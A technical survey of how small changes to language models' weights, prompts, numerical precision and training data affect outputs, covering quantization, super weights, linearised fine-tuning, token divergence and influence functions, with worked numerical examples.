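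They conclude that a large model's weights are surrounded by many nearby settings that do well on particular tasks. To demonstrate this, they drew up to 5,000 perturbations of the weights, kept the 50 that scored highest on a small set of examples, and had the resulting models vote on each answer. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods.

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They kept the model's weights fixed and added a random bias to its logits, with the same bias at every token and for every question. They then selected the best biases and took a vote in the same way. Under the original conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each was significantly better on three of the remaining six.

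They argue that the procedure works because it produces varied answers, filters out the bad sources and takes a vote. Sampling 50 answers from the unaltered OLMo model and voting scored 92.0% on Countdown, compared with 91.8% for the noisy weights. Filtering mattered more in weaker models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain voting scored 24.9%, noisy weights 33.2% and biased logits 40.4%.

The individual experts also helped little in this setting. The best perturbation raised OLMo's Countdown score by 11 points on the examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its search drew 300 perturbations per model and kept the 20 best. In 12 of 18 models, some of the 20 still helped on new questions, but on average only a fifth did.

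Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an expert. Gan and Isola define one as a model that does well on the benchmark, and they acknowledge that format matters. In their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's results on GSM8K, their method only fixed the format of a correct answer on 19.0% of the questions and corrected a wrong answer on 12.3%.

To first order, if a task score varies smoothly with the weights, a large enough gradient g is sufficient for a high density of perturbations that improve the score by a given margin. When independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight, the score rises by at least m with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds m/(σ‖g‖). If σ‖g‖ is 5 percentage points, 16% of perturbations gain 5 points or more. If it is 2 points, only 0.6% do. The correlation between a perturbation's effects on two tasks is the cosine of the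 angle between their gradients, so perpendicular gradients are enough to make perturbations look like specialists in one task.

Reversing a perturbation reverses its first-order effect, so at most half of all perturbations can help to first order. But Gan and Isola report that on some tasks most perturbations raised accuracy, which requires curvature as well as slope. They also measured density at a noise scale where the linear estimate reproduced between a quarter and a half of the tokens that changed in OLMo, though this fraction may differ for the Qwen models.

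The voting results are poor evidence for a thicket, since a frozen model with biased logits gives much the same gains. The logit experiments don't refute the density measurements, which concern individual perturbations. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights, and that models above seven billion parameters may behave differently.

### Rounding and deleting weights

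Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a grid of allowed values, and pruning sets some weights to zero. There are too many possible roundings and deletions to test one by one, so engineers use a perturbation series to choose among them.

At the end of training, the gradient of the loss should be close to zero, which leaves the second-order term as the main cost of a change δ:

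ΔL ≈ ½δᵀHδ

Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s, uses this formula to delete one weight and adjust the others to compensate. Minimising the cost subject to the weight w_q becoming zero gives

ΔL ≈ w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and the Hessian of the loss has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). Deleting only the first weight increases the loss by 2. Also raising the second weight to 1.75 reduces the increase to 0.875.

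A large model's full Hessian is too big to invert, so GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, applies the same idea to one matrix at a time. It rounds some weights and adjusts the rest to keep that matrix's output as close as possible to the original. *BARQ* (2026) derives the expected squared error in the output as

tr(ΔΣΔᵀ)

where Δ is the change in the matrix and Σ is the average of ξξᵀ over its inputs ξ. This is exact for a change of any size, because a matrix's output is linear in its own weights. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, Σ has only 16.8 million entries.

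Σ, the matrix of the inputs' mean squares and mean products, matters because rounding errors can cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose two inputs each have a mean square of 1 and a mean product of 0.9, so they are usually similar. Raising both of their weights by 0.1 gives an expected squared error of 0.038. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0.002, though the weights have moved just as far.

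Wanda, a pruning method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, avoids most of this calculation. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the size of its input. The square of this score is proportional to the output error from deleting that weight alone. Deleting a weight of 0.1 whose input has a mean square of 100 therefore causes more error than deleting a weight of 0.5 whose input has a mean square of 1. The score ignores interactions between weights.

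These formulas describe one matrix, and a better choice for one matrix can make the whole network worse. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) gives the example of a small network that multiplies three weights, 1.4, 2 and 0.72, to get 2.016. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, an error of 0.016. A more careful scheme adjusts each weight's target to make up for earlier rounding. After the first weight is rounded to 1, the second weight's target becomes 2.8, which rounds to 3. The third weight's target is then 0.672, which rounds to 1, so the output is 3 and the error is 0.984. If the third weight starts at 1.1 instead, the careful scheme is better, with an error of 0.08 compared with 1.08 for simple rounding.

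### From layer errors to perplexity

Engineers usually judge a quantized model by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, where lower is better. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, related it to the errors in the separate layers. For layer l, let t_l² be the expected squared error in its weights divided by the sum of their squares. If these errors are small enough, the expected perplexity is approximately

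PPL(W*) + Σ_l α_l t_l²

where W* stands for the original weights and α_l is a constant for each layer that does not depend on the rounding method. The name "linearity theorem" is slightly misleading. The estimate is linear in the squared errors, so it is a second-order estimate in the weight change.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity. The theorem can do without this if the rounding errors average to zero.
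- Perplexity is a smooth function of the weights nearby.
- After rescaling for the size of each layer's weights, the Hessian has no interactions between layers and is the same in every direction within a layer.

A layer's sensitivity, α_l, can be measured without computing a Hessian, by adding Gaussian noise to that layer alone at 15 levels and fitting the rise in perplexity. A solver then uses these sensitivities to decide how many bits each layer gets. Suppose two layers of equal size have α = 10 and α = 1, and four-bit rounding gives a squared error of t² = 0.01 in both. The predicted rise in perplexity is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11. Removing a bit doubles the grid spacing and roughly quadruples t², while adding a bit roughly quarters it. Giving the sensitive layer five bits and the other three takes the same memory but lowers the predicted rise to about 0.065.

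On Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions were close to the measured perplexity above about three bits per weight and diverged from it below that. The formula was also useful for choosing how many bits to give each layer. The unrounded model had a perplexity of 5.61 on Wikipedia text. At 3.25 bits per weight, perplexity rose to 7.11 with a comparable grid and the same precision in every layer, and to 6.39 with the solver's choice of precision for each layer. GPTQ gave 7.13.

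The formula works surprisingly well, given that its third assumption looks false. Granziol and Juarev found large interactions between layers, and Meterez and colleagues found that curvature varied enormously with direction. The formula probably still works because the rounding errors behave like random noise. When errors are independent and average to zero, the interaction terms in δᵀHδ also average to zero, and only the trace of each layer's block of the Hessian matters. Malinovskii and colleagues encourage this randomness by applying a random transformation to each layer's weights before rounding them.

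This argument doesn't apply to GPTQ, which chooses its errors in the weights to minimise the error in a layer's output. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the theorem instead measures error in the weights themselves. The two measures agree only if the layer's inputs are spread equally in all directions. Minimising output error works in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

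Errors that are not random can do much more damage than random errors of the same size. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found this when rounding activations rather than weights. After three-bit rounding, a model kept 0.1% of its accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern, compared with 68.1% after Gaussian noise of the same size. Giving the rounding errors random signs reduced their damage to the level caused by the noise.

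Perplexity can also hide the loss of particular abilities. In the same work, models whose perplexity had risen to between 1.2 and 1.5 times its original value kept 95.9% of their accuracy at continuing patterns but only 55.4% at retrieval. An accurate forecast of perplexity would not have revealed that difference.

### One weight that ruins a model

A few weights matter so much that deleting one can destroy a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and report one to six in each model they list. They compared deleting the super weight in Llama-7B with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights.

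| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight is in the W_down matrix of an early feed-forward block. It multiplies an unusually large input and produces a huge activation in one entry of the residual stream, which the residual connections carry through the rest of the network. Deleting the weight shrank this activation by 75% and made common words such as "the" much more likely. After a prompt ending "Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight deleted recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

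The linearity theorem would greatly underestimate the damage from deleting this weight. The matrix that contains it has about 45 million entries, so even if the super weight were 100 times the typical size, deleting it would give a t² of only about 0.0002, compared with roughly 0.01 for four-bit rounding. The theorem would therefore predict about one-fiftieth as much damage from deleting the weight as from rounding the layer. It assumes that every weight in a layer is equally sensitive, but Cui and Wang (2024) found in *Cherry on Top* that a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence while the vast majority have little.

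Measuring α_l with Gaussian noise would also miss the super weight, because noise that is small compared with this weight hardly changes it. Yu and colleagues found that enlarging super weights could improve accuracy very slightly. A small change to this weight may therefore have little effect even though deleting it is disastrous, so derivatives at the original weights can badly understate the damage.

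Normalisation can make the linear estimate inaccurate. Take a vector of 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. RMSNorm divides this vector by 15.7. If the large entry falls by 75% to 250, the divisor falls to 4.0, and every other entry comes out 3.9 times as large as before. The first-order estimate, using the exact derivative, gives a factor of 1.7.

Formulas that include a layer's inputs are much better at finding such weights. The super weight and its input are both large, so its Wanda score is very high. Yu and colleagues find super weights similarly, by running one prompt and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of W_down. This identifies the weight as important but doesn't predict that perplexity will rise to 1,211.

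In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models where they deleted weights at the published locations. In five other models, they deleted the weights of largest magnitude and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a large weight has little effect when its input is small.

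Whole layers may differ just as sharply. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) replaced each layer of a 135-million-parameter model with the average of its neighbours. The change in perplexity ranged from −0.6% to +63,419%, depending on the layer. This is weak evidence, since perplexity was measured on only ten sentences. If the errors are small, the constants α_l can capture differences between layers, though not differences within a layer.

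### When a linearised model predicts fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. To predict the result, we can replace the model with its first-order expansion around the pretrained weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

This linearised model is still non-linear in the text x but linear in the weights, so training it with a squared-error loss is ordinary linear regression. The result depends on the products J(x)J(x′)ᵀ of the Jacobians for pairs of examples, which form the neural tangent kernel. The linearised model accurately predicts the full network's behaviour if the network's Jacobian barely changes during training.

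The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows both outcomes when it is trained from a = b = 1 to output a target y at x = 1.

| Target y | Weights from the linearised model | Output of the real network with those weights | Weights from actual training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.05 each | 1.1025 | 1.049 each |
| 4 | 2.5 each | 6.25 | 2 each |

Here the kernel at x = 1 is a² + b². It starts at 2 and rises to 2.2 for the smaller target and to 8 for the larger one. Comparing the kernel before and after a short training run can therefore detect failure of the linear estimate in a real model, though it requires some of the training that the method was supposed to avoid.

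*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports that theorists first proved linearisation exact for infinitely wide networks, and that Malladi and colleagues applied it to adapting language models in 2023. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the proof assumes random starting weights and a squared loss, so support for linearisation in pretrained language models is empirical.

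*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the linearised model is a good approximation when regularisation keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones. This result is useful to someone who can choose how to train, but it is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning, because a strong enough penalty on moving the weights will keep almost any smooth model within its linear range.

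Linearity also matters when people combine fine-tuned models by adding their weight changes together, a practice called task arithmetic. In a linearised model, the effects of these changes on the output add up. In the network above, raising a by 0.5 adds 0.5 to f(1), and so does raising b by 0.5. Doing both adds 1.25 rather than 1, because the product of the two changes contributes another 0.25.

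First-order predictions that are correct for the training examples may not show how a weight change affects other text. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, which has about 1.3 billion parameters. Loss on the training examples fell, but perplexity on other text rose sharply, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test dropped from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the W_down matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

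They attribute the failure to super weights. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the 100 weights were probably just large. Whatever the cause, estimating the effect only on the training examples would not have revealed the damage. Anyone using a linearised model should also compute its predictions for texts that the training is not meant to affect.

### The same outputs can hide different responses to training

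Two models can give identical outputs on every input and respond very differently to the same training. In f(x) = abx, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. A gradient ascent step on f(1) with step size η adds ηb to a and ηa to b, so to first order f(1) rises by η(a² + b²), which is 2η for the first pair of weights and 100.01η for the second.

| Starting weights | Weights after a step of η = 0.001 | Rise in f(1) |
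| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (1.001, 1.001) | 0.0020 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.0001, 0.11) | 0.1000 |

The second network changes about 50 times as much. No test of the two networks' outputs before training could have revealed this, because the outputs were the same.

The weights of real transformers can be rescaled in the same way. In a gated feed-forward block, we can multiply one row of W_up by 10 and the matching column of W_down by 0.1 without changing the block's output. The row's gradient then becomes ten times smaller and the column's ten times larger.

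This matters less with Adam, the optimiser most developers use to train language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. With a step of 0.001, f(1) rises by 0.0020 from (1, 1) and by 0.0101 from (10, 0.1), so the ratio between the two rises is about 5 instead of 50.

Rescaling the weights also changes the effect of random noise. Adding noise of scale σ to both weights changes f(1) by about 1.4σ when the weights are (1, 1) and by about 10σ when they are (10, 0.1). The solution density that Gan and Isola measured at a fixed noise scale therefore depends partly on how a model's weights are scaled, which makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. Noise proportional to each weight's size would have the same effect on both networks. The linearity theorem measures error relative to the size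 of each layer's weights, so rescaling whole layers does not change its prediction.

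## Where text makes small changes large: prompts and generated tokens

The smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces one token's embedding with another, which may already be too large a change for a linear estimate. At the output, a small change in the logits either leaves the top token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. If the token is replaced, the model computes every later token from a different text.

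### Swapping one token

The first-order estimate for swapping a token works like attribution patching, with the token's embedding e as the activation being replaced:

ΔL ≈ ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

After one backward pass, estimating the effect of each possible token replacement takes one dot product. But the difference between the old and new tokens' embeddings is large. *Chaos in reason* reports that different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors in the first layer. The difference between two perpendicular embeddings of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either one.

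HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses this estimate to look for the swaps that most damage a model's predictions. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues ran a version of it on GPT-2, changing up to 30% of the tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages. At each chosen position, they tried the replacements with the highest estimated loss and kept the one with the highest actual loss.

| Replacement | Average loss |
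| --- | --- |
| None | 3.92 |
| Random token | 8.52 |
| Token with the highest estimate | 8.91 |
| Worst of the 50 tokens with the highest estimates | 11.03 |

The token with the highest estimate did only slightly more damage than a random one, which suggests that the linear estimate is weak for changes of this size. The comparison is rough because the program skipped swaps that didn't raise the loss, so the two versions of the attack may have changed different numbers of tokens. The experiment also didn't test the worst of 50 random tokens, so we can't tell how much of the damage in the last row came from the gradient and how much from trying 50 candidates.

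Some edits change the number of tokens, so the old and new vectors can't be paired and subtracted to get a difference to multiply by. A typo, for example, can split one token into three, which also moves every later token to a new position.

### Internal change and output change in corrupted prompts

Chan and colleagues also compared six kinds of corruption in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured the loss and the fraction of the generated text that changed (0 means the texts are identical). These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a corruption rate of 30%.

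| Corruption | Loss (3.92 when clean) | Change in generated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 0.39 |

Random tokens and random words changed the generated text by about the same amount, but random tokens raised the loss by about a third more. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the rate of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, the generated text changed more (0.93), but the loss fell to 6.73.

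The internal measurements gave yet another ordering. One was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary. With 30% random tokens, it changed more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but the loss rose by about 0.86 less in GPT-2, and the generated texts changed by almost the same amount in both families. The losses are not strictly comparable because the two families tokenize text differently.

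Single attention heads showed the same mismatch. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. In GPT-2, random tokens tended to spread out attention more in heads that behaved more like this (a rank correlation of 0.57), but restoring those heads' original activations did not recover more of the lost performance (−0.15). How strongly a head promotes the token it attends to correlated weakly with the spread in attention (0.13) but strongly with the recovered performance (0.74). These are only correlations across 144 heads in one small model, but they suggest that the size of an internal change can be a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

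### How a hidden change flips a token

During generation, a small change can remain in the activations for a long time before it affects the text. Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of runs whose prompt embeddings differed by a tiny random vector. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose the top token. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first and only the activations differed, by an amount that sometimes shrank. When the runs later chose different tokens, their activations moved apart quickly until the distance levelled off.

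They also limited how far back each token could attend. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never diverged. The runs diverged almost at once with very short attention windows, never with medium windows, and after a delay with long windows.

The result for medium windows makes sense given how far a change can travel. If each token attends to itself and the 10 tokens before it, a change can move forward by at most 10 tokens per layer, or 280 tokens in a 28-layer model. It can travel further only if it makes a later token different. If the two texts still match after 280 tokens, the change has disappeared completely.

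A token flips only when the change lets another logit overtake the top one, which happens most easily when the margin between the two is small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this margin matters by running TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in two 16-bit formats that round numbers differently.

On 100 mathematics problems, 59 of the answers diverged. At the point of divergence, the top two logits were exactly tied in bfloat16 in 30 of these answers and differed by at least 0.001 in the other 29. At matched points in the answers that agreed, the median margin between the top two logits was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in earlier layers was about the same size whether or not the answers diverged, so the margin was a much better predictor of divergence than the size of the error.

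### From a rare flip to a different text

If each token has probability p of flipping, and flips are independent, the probability that two runs diverge within n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

Measured rates of token flips can be higher. Companies usually process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects rounding. *MarginGate* (2026) compared runs at different batch sizes, counting only the tokens up to the first difference. Across five models and three sets of problems, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped.

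| Chance of a flip per token | Half of runs diverge within | Diverge within 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 63% |
| 0.3% | 231 tokens | 95% |
| 1.3% | 53 tokens | Over 99.99% |

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of flipping, whatever came before it, but real flips concentrate at near-ties. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has two exact ties, each with a 50% chance of flipping, and no risk anywhere else. The average chance per token is still 0.1%, but the chance of divergence is 75%. If instead half the prompts have a 0.2% risk per token and the other half have none, only 43% of runs diverge. An average flip rate therefore gives a rough idea of how soon texts will diverge, but a forecast for one prompt requires the margins between the top candidate tokens at each step of its answer.

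Predicting which token will replace the original is easier than predicting when the flip will happen. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the replacement in these batch-size tests was almost always one of the model's top few candidates. After the flip, the model continues from a different text, and derivatives computed on the original text do not describe that continuation.

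### Rounding error alone

Small numerical differences can arise even when the model and prompt stay the same, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0078, but starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. Each response was 1,000 tokens long, and each token was the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

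All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". This is direct evidence against the assumption that every token is equally likely to be where completions first differ, since the first differences would then have been scattered along the text.

Horace He found that the calculation gives the same result every time if the batch is the same. Results vary because the number of other requests on the server changes the batch size and so the order of the additions, not because the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. With code that keeps the order of the additions fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

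Rounding can also change whether an answer is correct. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always generated the most probable token. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 combinations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

| Model and format | Accuracy | Answer length |
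| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 32-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, bfloat16 | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |

With 30 problems, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has many more problems, the same DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in bfloat16, although over 90% of its answers diverged, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering and could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the ordinary Qwen model had a limit of 2,048. Longer answers have more places where a token can change, and they can differ more in length, which may explain much of the gap between the two models.

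One of their examples shows how coarse 16-bit logits can be. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit margin of about 0.125. In another, the two words were nearly tied, and the model chose "have". Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could account for the whole difference between the runs. Because of this rounding, a perturbation estimate could correctly predict a 0.01 change in the margin and still get the token wrong.

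Some partial fixes require less computation than running everything in 32-bit arithmetic. Du and colleagues recomputed the final multiplication, which produces the logits, in 32-bit arithmetic only when the margin was below 0.001. This raised the share of identical answers in their TinyLlama test from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight or more. *LLM-42* (2026) checks tokens after generating them and redoes any that fail, but only for requests that need repeatable output. When one request in 11 did, speed was within 3% of normal.

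### Is it chaos?

Jaca and colleagues interpret the divergence of their texts as a sign of chaos. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby paths grows on average as e^(λt), where t counts steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), this limits prediction because a change of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. If λ were 0.1 per token, a change of 0.0004 would reach size one after about 78 tokens, and a change one-tenth as large would do so after about 101.

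Distances between the texts stayed small and then jumped, so an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate λ robustly, and they measured the time until the first different token instead. They also point to recurring patterns in the activations that resemble those of known chaotic systems, and to estimates of fractal dimension, though these depended on how they measured distance.

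The jumps may have a simpler explanation, in which the disturbance to the margin stays about the same size until it meets a near-tie. If margins near zero are equally common at every size, a disturbance one-tenth as large flips tokens one-tenth as often, so the average wait for a flip is ten times longer. An average of 78 tokens would become 780 rather than 101.

Repeating the experiment with initial changes of widely different sizes could distinguish these explanations. The two sizes in the main runs are too close together, and both are near the rounding floor, so the test would need 32-bit arithmetic. The existing results are good evidence that text generation is sensitive to tiny changes, but weak evidence that the changes grow exponentially.

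Small differences can grow exponentially when the discrete step is removed. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a loop that feeds a model "soft tokens", which blend the embeddings of candidate tokens according to their probabilities. In one run of a small Qwen model, with a direction for hostility applied at layer 12, the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, enough to double a small difference about every eight steps. Yet the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps. Because the activations can be chaotic while the text is predictable, measuring one is not a reliable guide to the other.

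### Predicting averages instead of one text

A single text can change abruptly, so it is often better to predict the probabilities of many texts. If the model samples each token according to its probability, the probability of any given text is a product of smooth functions of the logits, so the average score over all possible texts is also smooth.

Suppose an answer can begin with token A or B, and is correct 80% of the time if it begins with A and 60% of the time if it begins with B. If a change moves A's logit from 0.02 above B's to 0.02 below it, a model that always picks the top token switches from A to B, and its expected accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. If the model samples instead, the probability of A falls from 0.505 to 0.495, and expected accuracy falls from 70.1% to 69.9%.

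For a change of size ε to the weights or activations, the first-order effect on the average score S̄ is

dS̄/dε = average of S × d(log p)/dε

where S is the score of a sampled text and p is its probability. This uses only texts from the unchanged model, so nobody has to run the changed one.

Even when an average changes smoothly, a perturbative estimate of it can be accurate only for very small changes. If a change makes every token in a 1,000-token text 0.1% more likely, the text becomes 2.7 times as likely, but the linear estimate is 2 times. Averaging also helps little with prompt edits. If we used the edited prompt a fraction ε of the time, the average score would be exactly linear in ε, but we would have to run the edited prompt to find the slope.

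The main difficulty is sampling noise. To detect a one-point change in an accuracy of about 50%, with a standard error of half a point, we need about 20,000 sampled answers from each version of the model. Using the same random draws for both versions reduces the noise only while their texts match. The derivative formula avoids running the second version but is also noisy, because d(log p)/dε is a sum with one random term per token. These terms are uncorrelated, so if they are similar in size, the sum's standard deviation is about 32 times larger for 1,000 tokens than for one.

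Yuan and colleagues found that averaging over sampled answers reduced the differences in accuracy between hardware settings. For the DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in bfloat16, accuracy varied by 1.7 points across six settings with 16 answers per problem, and by 0.4 points with 64. They attribute the remaining variation largely to limited precision, but sampling noise alone could produce this much. At 50% accuracy, the standard error can be up to 2.3 points with 16 answers per problem (480 in total) and up to 1.1 points with 64 (1,920 in total). Rounding may have acted like a new random seed, changing individual answers without changing the model's underlying accuracy.

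Researchers can also compare token probabilities directly, without scoring whole texts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much these probabilities varied across models, batch sizes and types of chip. Such comparisons detect a disturbance before it changes any token, but they do not show how a later token change would affect the answer.

Averages can hide large changes in individual answers. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct between the two 16-bit formats on 100 mathematics problems, its number of correct answers rose from 27 to 28, but 10 answers became right and 9 became wrong. A correct forecast of average accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes. Different texts can also lead to the same result. On a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of the same model's answers were identical in both formats, but the programs gave matching test results on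 97.6% of the problems.

Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to see in an average. If a harmful action occurs in one run in 10,000 and a change doubles its frequency, the average rises by only 0.01 percentage points. The chance that a sample of 1,000 runs contains no instance of the action would fall from 90% to 82%.

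## Predicting how a trained model responds to a change in its training

A change to the training data affects the finished model only through training, which can take many thousands of steps. Retraining without each document in turn would take far too much compute, so most prediction methods ignore the intermediate steps. They treat the finished weights as the minimum of a loss function and estimate how far that minimum moves when the data change slightly.

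### The influence function

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, θ* the weights that minimise it, and ℓ_z the loss on one example z. If z gets extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + εℓ_z(θ) instead. The gradient of this sum must be zero at the new minimum, θ* + Δ, which to first order gives

∇J(θ*) + HΔ + ε∇ℓ_z(θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of J. The first term is zero because θ* is a minimum, so

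Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_z(θ*)

This is the influence function. Setting ε = −1/N removes the example. To first order, the loss on a test question q then changes by ∇ℓ_q · Δ.

Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of ten numbers by minimising ½(θ − y)². The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by 0.9, to 4.1. The true new average is 4. With 1,000 numbers instead of ten, the predicted and true changes differ by 0.1%.

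For a language model, one can solve for H⁻¹∇ℓ_q once, using repeated Hessian-vector products or a stored approximation such as EK-FAC, and then take its dot product with the loss gradient of each training example. Computing those gradients takes about as much work as training for one pass over the same data.

The derivation assumes that training has converged, that the minimum is an isolated point, and that H has an inverse. All three assumptions hold for simple models such as regularised logistic regression, but they generally fail for neural networks.

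### When the minimum is a curve

The two-weight loss L = ½(ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1, so its minima form a curve. On that curve the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so it has no inverse. At a = b = 1, the curvature is 2 in the direction (1, 1) and zero in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve.

Sometimes this does no harm. If we add an example with the same input and a correct output of 1.1, the equation for Δ requires only that the changes in a and b add up to 0.1ε. Infinitely many changes satisfy it, but to first order they all raise the output ab by 0.1ε.

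Now suppose the first layer also feeds a second output, equal to a, and the new example gives 1.1 as the correct value of that output. The equation for Δ then has no solution. Moving along the curve does not raise the original loss, so for any positive ε, however small, the true minimum jumps to a = 1.1 and b = 0.909. A series in powers of ε cannot describe this jump.

A large network can have many such flat directions, since its training data may leave many combinations of weights undetermined. Unfinished training adds another problem, because the Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, as Meterez and colleagues found. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the formula predicts that giving a training example more weight will raise the loss on that example.

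### Damping

The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and λ is a positive number called the damping. Adding λI makes every eigenvalue positive, so the matrix has an inverse.

But the result can depend heavily on λ. In the example with the second output, the damped formula predicts that a will rise by about 5.0ε when λ = 0.01 and by about 0.52ε when λ = 0.1. When ε is tiny, neither prediction is close to the jump to 1.1.

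With very large damping, curvature stops mattering, and the predicted influence of one example on another is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence functions to weight the examples behind a steering vector, compares its scores with these simpler dot products. It argues for keeping the curvature on the grounds that doing so favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

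The method used to solve the equation can also add damping. LiSSA, a common choice, builds up the inverse by repeating s ← v + (1 − h)s, for a single curvature h. If v = 1 and h = 0.5, the first four values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, close to the true answer of 2. With h = 0.01, the fourth value is 3.9, but the true answer is 100. Stopping early therefore shrinks the estimate most in flat directions, much as a larger λ would.

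### What the damped estimate approximates

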